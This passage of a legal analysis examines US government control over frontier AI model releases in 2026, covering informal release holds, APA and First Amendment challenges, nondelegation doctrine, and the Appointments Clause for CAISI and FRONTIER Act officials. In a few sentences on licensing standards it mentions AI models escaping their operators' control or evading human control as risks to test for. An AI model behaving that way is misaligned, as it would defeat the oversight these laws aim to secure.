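- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

None of these layers gives a government official a say in whether a model is released. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for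 safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A separate draft order for a private regulator modeled on FINRA had stalled.

Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the accord, the new term refers broadly to AI rather than to a machine smarter than people, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An executive order cannot change the definitions in existing statutes, so neither the new name nor the definition gives anyone power over a release. If Congress later copied the definition into a licensing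 law, it would help decide which systems needed a license.

### Whether a request can be a license

A license is permission without which a release is unlawful. The request to OpenAI was not a license by that test, because OpenAI would have broken no known law by opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The APA's broader definition also includes an agency "approval" or "other form of permission", but it still depends on an agency having something to permit.

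The Center for American Progress argues that the request got its force from the threat of an export order. Any developer that received a request in late June knew of the export order issued against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Under Secretary Kessler's July testimony about developers that stay out of the voluntary process made the threat plainer. On this view, a developer can refuse the request but may then receive an export order, which it would find very hard to challenge in court.

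This explains the pressure on developers well, but export law applies only to foreign users. The threat is strongest against a company that cannot quickly tell those users from Americans.

### Final agency action

Unless another statute provides for review, a developer could challenge a request under the APA only if the request was "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that such an action must complete the agency's decision-making process and must either determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

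Under *Bennett*, a document can be final agency action even if it doesn't look like an order. The Fish and Wildlife Service had issued an opinion advising another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, to keep more water in certain reservoirs to protect two species of fish. Ranchers who wanted the water sued. The Court rejected the government's argument that the opinion was only advice, and found it final because it changed the Bureau's legal position. The Bureau could harm some fish without penalty only if it followed the opinion's conditions.

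The GPT-5.6 request did not change OpenAI's legal position, and any penalty would have required a separate export order. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit over a similar request in *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003). Commission staff had told a manufacturer that they intended to find its sprinklers hazardous and asked it to take voluntary corrective action. The court held that there was no final agency action, although ignoring the staff could have led to a formal case.

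A developer would have a stronger case for judicial review if an official told it that release without approval was illegal. In *CSI Aviation Services v. Department of Transportation* (2011), the same court reviewed a letter telling a charter-flight broker that it was operating without required authority. The letter stated a firm legal position, and the broker had to choose between changing its business and risking penalties.

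An unwritten request is also harder to prove. A judge normally reviews the agency's record, and a phone call may leave none. The developer would have to establish who called, what the caller asked for and whether the caller spoke for an agency. Judges can review unwritten policies, as a trial judge in Washington did in *R.I.L-R v. Johnson* (2015). In that case, families seeking asylum used detention figures and other evidence to show that immigration officials had changed their practice. A single request to one company leaves much less evidence of a pattern.

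The government also benefits when a hold is short. The hold on GPT-5.6 ended in twelve days, which is long enough for a court to rule on an emergency motion but rarely long enough for a full decision on the merits. Judges sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur between the same parties and always ends too quickly for a ruling. A company that releases several models a year would have a fair argument that its case qualifies.

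### Informal threats

The First Amendment also bars officials from using threats against a private party to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent notices to a book distributor listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but its notices thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers also visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor pulled the books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, holding that the commission had set up a system of censorship without the safeguards of a court.

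In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the rule to a financial regulator. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurers, had privately offered to go easy on Lloyd's of London for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the NRA pursue its claim. It asked whether a listener could reasonably take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant evidence includes the official's words, tone and regulatory power, how the listener understood the message, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

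A developer in OpenAI's position would have some of this evidence. The government had just shut down a competitor's models, and Altman's "bad news" suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay. But OpenAI also said it was working with the government, and it has not publicly described any threat. Kessler's testimony came later, so it would help more in a suit over a future request than in one over GPT-5.6.

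A developer would find it hardest to show that the government aimed at speech. Vullo allegedly objected to the NRA's advocacy, while officials reviewing a model would say they were worried about hacking. If a court treated a model's release as conduct, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would give the developer little help. The claim would be much stronger if officials demanded changes in a model's political answers as a condition of approval. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine such demands being made in secret, but offers no evidence that anyone has made one.

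A developer could seek an injunction on constitutional grounds even if its APA claim failed, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Trudeau v. FTC* (2006) that the APA's waiver of the government's immunity from suit also covers cases without a final agency action. Damages would be harder to win. After the Supreme Court's decision in *NRA v. Vullo*, an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

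Customers who lost access would have a weaker case than the developer. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content. AI companies likewise sometimes limit a release without a government request.

### Who gave the green light

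OpenAI does not name any official in its account of the request. The omission matters because the people involved have very different powers. The NSA Director can designate a covered model under the June order, but no statute gives the NSA a general power to approve commercial software. The National Cyber Director is a Senate-confirmed official whose job by law is to advise and coordinate. The White House chief of staff needs no confirmation and has no regulatory power. The Secretary of Commerce can require export licenses, but the order gives the Secretary only a consulting role.

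Without a statute, even the President could not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. An adviser acting for the President has no more power than the President does. The APA also forbids an agency to impose a sanction outside the authority Congress gave it, and its definition of a sanction includes a limit on a company's freedom to act.

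The government's defense is that an adviser who only makes requests exercises no authority. The Constitution reserves significant authority for properly appointed officers, but anyone may give advice or make a request. In *Does v. Musk* (2025), a Maryland judge found that Elon Musk, formally a presidential adviser, had probably acted as an officer in closing the headquarters of the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court put the ruling on hold, largely because agency officials had approved or ratified the decisions. A properly appointed officer could likewise adopt an adviser's decision about a model, but would still need a statute covering the release, and no statute covers a purely domestic release.

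In defending the request, the government could call it voluntary, but it would then concede that developers could ignore it. It could instead tie the request to export law and invoke that law's exemption from APA review, but it would then admit that a regulatory power backed the request, which a developer alleging coercion would need to show.

### Licensing or cooperation

Supporters of the June order see it as an ordinary partnership. BGR calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as a continuation of the Biden administration's 2023 agreements, in which leading developers promised to test their systems before release. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government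 contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

The Center for American Progress calls the same arrangement a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It worries about favoritism as much as delay. In its hypothetical examples, an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or holds back one company's release while a competitor in which the President's family has invested goes ahead. The Center also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

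The supporters are right that the government may ask to test a model, and that a company's agreement can be voluntary even if it would lose some advantages by refusing. The critics have the better case on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back the finished model until officials were satisfied. Whether that was coercion depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which is not known because it did not refuse.

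The companies best placed to test the question in court have reasons not to. They depend on the same officials for export decisions, and several sell to the government. Their agreement to the August framework would also be the government's main evidence in any lawsuit. The September accord would be weaker evidence because the companies promised only to check their own models and did not agree to wait for anyone's approval.

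## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and how much Congress may delegate

Only Congress can create a power to forbid a purely domestic release. The Senate bill that comes closest to creating one is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill bans some releases but sets no standard for models to meet. A licensing law would need a standard, and the wording of that standard would largely decide whether the law survived a nondelegation challenge.

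### The testing program

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", such as escaping its operators' control or threatening critical infrastructure. The testers would include "red teams", experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found.

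The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a covered developer, with a duty to take part, once it takes steps to start a training run of that size. It would have to give the Secretary the model's code, training data, weights and design details on request.

Until a company complies with these duties, the bill bans it from releasing or selling a covered system or giving access to it outside the company's custody. The company could still use an untested model internally, and after taking part in the program it could release the model even if the report was bad.

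However, the bill neither defines "participate" nor sets a deadline for finishing the tests. A developer might hand over everything requested, wait a month, then release its model and claim that it had participated. The Energy Department could argue that participation lasts until the final report, which would let it delay a model's release by testing slowly. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between those readings.

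The bill addresses licensing only by requiring the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements to Congress, as part of a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would be due within 360 days of enactment, and the Secretary would have to update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban has no expiry date of its own, but it would have little effect without a program to join.

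The Secretary could propose a rule replacing the 10^26 threshold with another definition, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Almost a year later, in September 2026, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In their letter, they cited recent break-ins by AI agents and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

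Senate negotiators were also working on a stronger proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A power to block "unsafe" models is much closer to a license than anything in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and Congress would have to define "unsafe" or let an official define it.

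### The two laws that failed

The Constitution does not expressly forbid Congress to delegate its legislative power. The nondelegation doctrine, which limits such delegation, comes from the document's structure, as Whittingham explains in *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine*. Every law leaves something for officials to decide, and judges have struggled to say when carrying out a law becomes making one.

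The Supreme Court has found only twice that Congress delegated too much power, both times in 1935 and under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law meant to revive the economy. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a part of the Act that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, because Congress had not stated when or why he should impose the ban.

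Another part let the President approve "codes of fair competition", often drafted by trade groups, that governed wages, hours and business practices across whole industries. The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were convicted of breaking the code for live poultry. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, a unanimous Court threw out the convictions. The Act listed general aims, such as rehabilitating industry, but set almost no limits on what a code could contain.

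The Court has since let Congress give agencies some very broad instructions, such as to license broadcasters in the "public interest", set "just and reasonable" rates, and adopt air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In each case it used the rest of the statute to narrow the phrase's meaning.

### Gundy and the stricter alternative

*Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a 2006 law that required sex offenders to register. Congress let the Attorney General specify how the law applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three. Justice Kagan's lead opinion found the delegation constitutional because it read the statute as requiring the Attorney General to register those people as soon as feasible, which left little discretion.

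Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought Congress had let a prosecutor write the criminal law. His dissent would allow Congress to delegate in three situations:

- Congress has made the policy decision, and officials "fill up the details".
- Congress has written a rule that applies only if officials find certain facts.
- The task already belongs to the executive or the courts, as some foreign affairs powers do.

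Gorsuch would ask whether the statute identifies the facts officials must consider and the criteria for judging them, and whether Congress or the executive made the policy choice.

Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority wanted to. Justice Kavanaugh did not take part, and later wrote that Gorsuch's views might deserve further consideration. A stricter doctrine therefore seemed to be one or two votes short of a majority.

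### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much Congress may delegate in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 statute requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress did not set the amount but told the FCC to collect enough to be "sufficient". In early 2022 the FCC was charging companies 25.2% of their interstate and international revenue. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had handed over its power to tax.

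Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, applied the intelligible principle test. Under this test, Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its power, and must set standards that let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed them. Congress must give more guidance when the power is broader, so an agency that can affect the whole economy needs more than one that decides a narrow technical question.

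The majority found a clear policy in the statute that if most Americans have an affordable and essential communications service, others should have it too. It also found that the statute set boundaries by limiting who may benefit and which services qualify. The word "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum for the amount. The majority observed that ordering 500 boxes of pizza would not follow an instruction to order sufficient food for five people.

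Consumers' Research also argued that a law raising money must set a rate or a dollar cap. The majority answered with a hypothetical law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion. That cap would leave the agency free to do almost as it liked, whereas a well-defined standard in words can limit an agency tightly.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that the intelligible principle test is stricter when the delegated power is greater, and that for a domestic tax it requires a rate or at least a cap. He did not apply his *Gundy* approach because the challengers had not asked the Court to replace the test. He also argued that a phrase accepted in one field is not automatically acceptable in another. "Public interest" may be specific enough for licensing broadcasters, who share a limited set of publicly owned frequencies, but too vague elsewhere.

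Roberts, who had joined the *Gundy* dissent, was in the majority this time, as were Kavanaugh and Barrett. Lower courts must follow the majority's test. Gorsuch's two opinions still matter to anyone drafting a law meant to last, because he called on the Court to return to the older approach "someday, soon".

### Three licensing standards

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill as written should survive a delegation challenge under either approach. In it, Congress itself sets the threshold, the ban and the condition for lifting it, and leaves the Secretary to design tests and collect information. A licensing law would have to delegate more, because an official would decide which models to keep off the market.

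A law that simply told the Secretary to license a model if it is "safe" would be risky under the majority's approach but would probably survive, because judges try to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), workplace regulators had cut the limit for benzene, a cancer-causing chemical, from ten parts per million to one. Four justices concluded that "safe" does not mean free of risk and that the agency first had to find a significant danger, partly because a broader reading might have made the statute an unconstitutional delegation. A court could narrow an AI law in the same way.

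The court would need statutory text to help it define "safe." The Food and Drug Administration has judged the safety of new drugs since 1938, but it does so for the uses on a drug's label, and a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of an adverse incident would not help much either. It includes any behavior contrary to a model's instructions, which even good models sometimes show, and a "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets. If "safe" meant free of such incidents, the Secretary could refuse almost any model, including one whose only fault was that it might replace workers.

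Under Gorsuch's approach, the standard "safe" would almost certainly fail because the law would leave the Secretary to decide which harms count, how likely they must be and whether a model's benefits can outweigh them. The government could cite drug law, which uses the same word, as precedent, but Gorsuch's argument about the "public interest" would apply equally to "safe".

A second possibility is to license a model only if it poses "no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". This should pass the majority's test comfortably, especially if Congress defined catastrophe by minimum casualties and damage, as the FRONTIER Act does. The policy would be to prevent disasters, and the boundary would exclude lesser harms such as offensive answers or lost jobs. Congress has used "unreasonable risk" in laws on chemicals and consumer products. In *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su* (2023), a federal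 appeals court upheld the vaguer standard for workplace safety rules, "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, though Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to take it.

The same wording would probably fail Gorsuch's test because of the word "unreasonable". Congress would have decided which harms matter, but the Secretary would decide how much risk the country should accept in return for a useful model. The government's best answer is that "unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, which judges have developed for centuries. The dissent accepted a similar argument for "just and reasonable" utility rates. But a judge or jury in a negligence case evaluates one past accident, while a licensing official would have to predict the effects of a technology with almost no record of catastrophes.

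Congress could also write the list itself. The law might require refusal if a model, on a specified test, completes more than 30% of a set of attacks on simulated power-grid controls, with similar entries for biological weapons and for evading human control. This version would satisfy the majority's approach because the list supplies the boundaries. It would also satisfy Gorsuch's, since Congress has made the rule and the Secretary only determines whether the facts trigger it. The Court approved a similar arrangement in *J. W. Hampton*, the 1928 tariff case, where Congress had set a duty of four cents per pound on one chemical and let the President change it by up to 50% to match differences in production costs.

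A numerical threshold limits the Secretary only if Congress also specifies the test. A Secretary who could write the test questions could make a 30% threshold as strict or lenient as they wanted. That would be a milder form of the $5 trillion problem.

More seriously, a list goes out of date quickly. Developers could train models to avoid the listed tests, and new dangers would appear that Congress had not named. The majority in *Consumers' Research* reasoned that if Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete, so the justices accepted a definition that the FCC could update under fixed criteria. That reasoning favors a standard such as "catastrophic harm" over a fixed list, but only for judges who apply the majority's test.

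All three versions would be easier to defend against a nondelegation challenge if the license covered only exports. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays a smaller role in national security and foreign policy, and Gorsuch agreed that delegations in foreign affairs had historically caused fewer problems. A license to release a model to Americans is mainly a domestic regulation, even if it is motivated by fear of foreign hackers.

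### Approval by Congress

Congress could try to keep a list current by letting the Secretary change it and reserving the final decision for itself, but *INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits how it can do this.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, but an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. Federal immigration law let either house of Congress cancel such a suspension, and the House did so by resolution. The Supreme Court held that this "legislative veto" was unconstitutional. To change a person's legal rights, Congress must pass a measure through both houses and present it to the President to sign or veto.

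The Hawley-Blumenthal bill complies with this rule, because a joint resolution must pass both houses and be presented to the President before it becomes law. A version that let the Senate Commerce Committee block a new threshold would violate it. So would a law allowing one house to overturn the Secretary's decision on a particular license, much as the House overturned the Attorney General's decision to let Chadha stay in the country.

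A court that found such a veto unconstitutional might not strike down the rest of the law. In *Chadha* the Court removed the veto and left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in place. If the same happened to an AI law, the Secretary would keep the power to change the list, and Congress would lose its check on that power. Many members might not have voted for the law on those terms.

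Requiring a joint resolution avoids that danger but makes changes slow. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill creates no fast procedure for approving a new definition. The 10^26 threshold could therefore stay in force long after developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by contrast, major rules generally take effect after 60 days unless Congress enacts a resolution rejecting them. That is faster, but the President can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both houses to stop a rule the President supports.

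Advance approval is the safest arrangement under the nondelegation doctrine because Congress itself enacts every change. In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kavanaugh suggested a similar arrangement for independent agencies, which might have to submit their rules to Congress before the rules take effect.

### The drafting trade-off

A drafter worried about *Loper Bright* and major questions would write something like, "The Secretary may refuse a license to any model that, in the Secretary's judgment, presents an unreasonable risk, and may define that term by rule." That sentence expressly grants the power to refuse a license and lets the Secretary, rather than judges, define unreasonable risk. But a developer could cite the same sentence to argue that Congress had left the important decision to the Secretary.

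Gorsuch argued in his dissent that courts can use the major questions doctrine to read an unclear statute narrowly, but that this does not help when Congress clearly gives its power away. Kavanaugh, in his concurrence, was comfortable with the intelligible principle test partly because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine had already reduced the dangers of broad delegation. A law drafted to satisfy both doctrines would weaken that reassurance, and his vote might be harder to predict.

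Congress can reduce the conflict between the major questions and nondelegation doctrines by granting a power explicitly and limiting the grounds for using it. The major questions doctrine requires Congress to state clearly that the Secretary may keep a model off the market, but not to let the Secretary choose the reasons. For example, "The Secretary shall refuse a license to a model that exceeds a threshold in section 5" is clear enough for the major questions doctrine and specific enough for either nondelegation test.

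Any term the Secretary may define is one that Congress has not fully defined, so the main choice is which terms to leave to the Secretary. Congress should define "catastrophic harm" and the amount of risk it will accept, and let the Secretary define technical matters such as how to run a test or count training operations. An agency's expertise is most useful on those matters, and a court is least likely to see them as policy.

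Even if a developer's nondelegation claim fails, the court may read the law to give the licensing agency less power than it had been using. Before *Consumers' Research*, the FCC had long treated the statute's criteria for subsidized services as factors to weigh against one another. The majority upheld the law by reading each criterion as a requirement that a service had to meet.

### Factors, findings and sunset dates

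Congress often tries to strengthen a broad delegation by listing factors the agency "shall consider". Such a list helps under the majority's test if it rules some decisions out, but it can hurt under Gorsuch's because he saw the FCC's many factors and principles as a "primordial soup" from which the agency could justify almost anything. Suppose an AI law told the Secretary to consider catastrophic risk, economic benefit, competition with China and civil liberties. One official could approve a model for its benefits while another refused the same model for its risks, and both would have followed the law. A short list ranked by priority would be better, and the statute should make clear whether a model must satisfy every item.

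Required findings are more useful. Congress could require the Secretary, before refusing a license, to find in writing that a named test showed a named capability. Gorsuch's approach depends heavily on such fact-finding, and a court could check the finding against the test results. The Supreme Court criticized the President's oil order in *Panama Refining* partly because it contained no findings. But findings cannot replace a standard, because an official who must find that a model is "not safe" still has to decide what "safe" means.

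A sunset date has the least legal value. The length of a delegation is not a factor in either test, and Congress had limited the National Industrial Recovery Act to two years. The Court decided *Schechter* 20 days before the Act was due to expire. The seven-year limit in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is still worth having in practice because it would force Congress to revisit a threshold written in 2025.

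These devices work better together, as *Touby v. United States* (1991) shows. Chemists were making new "designer" drugs faster than the government could ban them through its normal process. Congress let the Attorney General ban a drug for up to a year, with a possible six-month extension, if doing so was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General first had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health. The Court upheld the law unanimously, even though breaking a temporary ban was a crime. In *Gundy*, Gorsuch wrote that the decision may have begun to point the Court back toward the right questions.

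An AI law could follow the same plan. Congress would list the capabilities that require refusal, and the Secretary could add another for one year after finding an imminent hazard. Congress could make the addition permanent only by joint resolution. The analogy is weakest on evidence, because the government could show that people were already abusing a designer drug but would want to act on a dangerous model before anyone had used it. Congress would therefore have to specify which kinds of test results could replace a history of harm.

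## The FRONTIER Act, CAISI and who may sign a final approval

The Constitution limits who may make a binding decision for the executive branch, so a licensing law with a precise standard could still fail in court if the wrong official applied it. Two House proposals from the summer of 2026 would give much of the work to officials whom the Commerce Secretary appoints without a Senate vote. Both show how Congress might divide the work between technical experts and a Senate-confirmed official, though neither requires a license to release a model.

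### What the two proposals would do

Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the earlier text, a House discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on June 4. The sponsors wanted comments on the 269-page draft before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish CAISI and appoint its director, who would evaluate AI systems, publish voluntary guidelines and advise the rest of the government.

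The director would also have some binding powers, including writing the rules for the private auditors that check developers, licensing those auditors, and suspending or revoking their licenses. The director could order a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an extra audit, but could not block a release. The draft would bar any government from regulating a developer's activity using information the developer gave CAISI for its work. A law that made CAISI's test results a ground for refusing a license would have to remove or narrow that clause.

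The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue its rules and license auditors, and could also raise the bill's computing and revenue thresholds, order extra assessments, and decide whether a developer had removed too much from a published audit report.

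The Secretary alone would control emergency orders and would have to consult the Under Secretary about them, but could ignore the advice. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way, the developer could sue, so a letter from CAISI's director imposing such a restriction would be unenforceable.

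Neither text expressly lets the Secretary reverse the other decisions of the Under Secretary or the CAISI director. Much of the constitutional analysis depends on whether judges would assume the Secretary has that power anyway.

### The status of the bills and of CAISI

The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23 (U.S. Congress, bill history). A month later, one of its sponsors, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia), was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the Senate's testing bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't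 pass before this Congress ends.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, the figure in the June draft, but withdrew it. Under the House Science Committee's text (2026), the Secretary would establish the center "acting through" an Under Secretary.

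Until a bill of this kind becomes law, CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Secretary, who can also close it. President Biden's Commerce Secretary set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, but the appropriation does not give it power over private companies.

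CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director. ABC News adds that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference in the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the President could bring it more money and influence.

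### Who is an officer

The Appointments Clause applies to officers of the United States but not to ordinary federal employees, whom agencies can hire through their normal personnel systems. The basic test for who is an officer comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer, and that Congress cannot appoint officers itself. With those members, the commission could still gather information and publish reports, but it could not write rules, sue violators or decide who qualified for public campaign money.

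Today CAISI only gathers and reports information, so its scientists can test a model and report their findings to the Secretary without being officers. But a person who can refuse permission to release the model has the kind of power that *Buckley* reserved for officers.

An official can be an officer without the power to make final decisions. *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) concerned special trial judges in the Tax Court, who in some large cases could only propose a decision for a regular judge to adopt. The Supreme Court held that they were officers because a statute created their position and they had significant discretion in running trials. They took testimony, ruled on evidence and enforced orders to produce documents.

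*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) extended that reasoning to the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of these judges, selected by SEC staff rather than the commissioners, had fined Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the investment business for misleading presentations to people planning their retirement. The Court held that the judges are officers because they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant discretion in hearings, so the commission itself had to appoint them.

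Under *Lucia*, if Congress gave a refused developer the right to a formal hearing, the Secretary would personally have to appoint the administrative law judge. The FRONTIER Act lets a hearing officer "designated by the Secretary" conduct the hearing on an emergency order. A designation signed by the Secretary would probably be enough, but one made by the personnel office would repeat the commission's mistake.

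The Court has never defined "significant authority" precisely. In *Lucia*, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that an officer is anyone with an ongoing statutory duty, however minor. If a majority adopted that view, even a scientist whom Congress directed to certify test results might need a formal appointment.

### Principal and inferior officers

The usual test for telling inferior officers from principal ones, who need Senate confirmation, comes from *Edmond v. United States* (1997), a challenge to judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to a Coast Guard criminal appeals court without a Senate vote. Justice Scalia's opinion defined inferior officers as those whose work Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise at some level. The judges met that definition because a superior could remove them from their assignments without giving a reason and a higher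 military court could reverse their decisions.

The Commerce Secretary appointed the patent judges in *Arthrex* and would also appoint the AI officials. The director of the patent office assigned those judges to cases and set policies for them, but five justices found this supervision too weak because the director could not reverse their decisions. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that only a properly appointed principal officer may issue a final decision binding the executive branch.

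*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) shows how readily the Court may find that a superior has control. The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer medical experts who rate preventive treatments. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers must cover highly rated treatments at no charge to patients. A Texas business that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs argued that the task force's members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed.

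Six justices held that the members were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss them at will and could review and block a recommendation before insurers had to comply. The statute did not spell out either power, and the challengers had a good textual argument, since Congress had called the members "independent" and had protected them from political pressure "to the extent practicable". Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the general rule that an official who appoints someone may also dismiss them, on the Secretary's broad supervision of the public health agencies, and on the period of at least a year before a recommendation became binding.

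*Braidwood* supports the constitutionality of the FRONTIER Act. The bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the Secretary, who makes the appointment, could end it at any time. The bill also does not bar the Secretary from overturning an Under Secretary's rule or licensing decision, whereas the patent law in *Arthrex* allowed only the patent judges to rehear their cases.

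A developer would reply that the sponsors expressly gave the Secretary the final word on emergency orders, so by leaving similar language out of the provisions on rules and auditors, they might have meant to give it to the Under Secretary there. That argument is reasonable under ordinary principles of interpretation, but it would probably lose, because judges prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional and because a department head normally supervises the department. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence allowing the Secretary to review any decision of the Under Secretary.

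The power to dismiss an official may not be enough by itself. If a Secretary fires the CAISI director for a bad decision, the decision still stands unless the Secretary can also change it. In *Edmond* and *Braidwood* the superiors had both powers, so neither case settles whether one power would be enough.

### Whether Congress allowed the appointment

An inferior officer's appointment can still be invalid. The President must nominate every officer, with Senate confirmation, unless Congress has "by Law" given the choice to the President alone, a court or a department head. The Secretary of Commerce is a department head, but the Under Secretary for AI Security and the director of CAISI are not, so Congress could not let them appoint officers.

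This requirement divided the justices in *Braidwood*. The statute let the head of a health agency "convene" the Task Force but did not mention appointing its members. The majority read "convene" to include choosing the members, and found that a 1966 reorganization plan had transferred that power to the Secretary. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, argued in dissent that Congress had to grant the appointment power more clearly and that the members therefore needed Senate confirmation.

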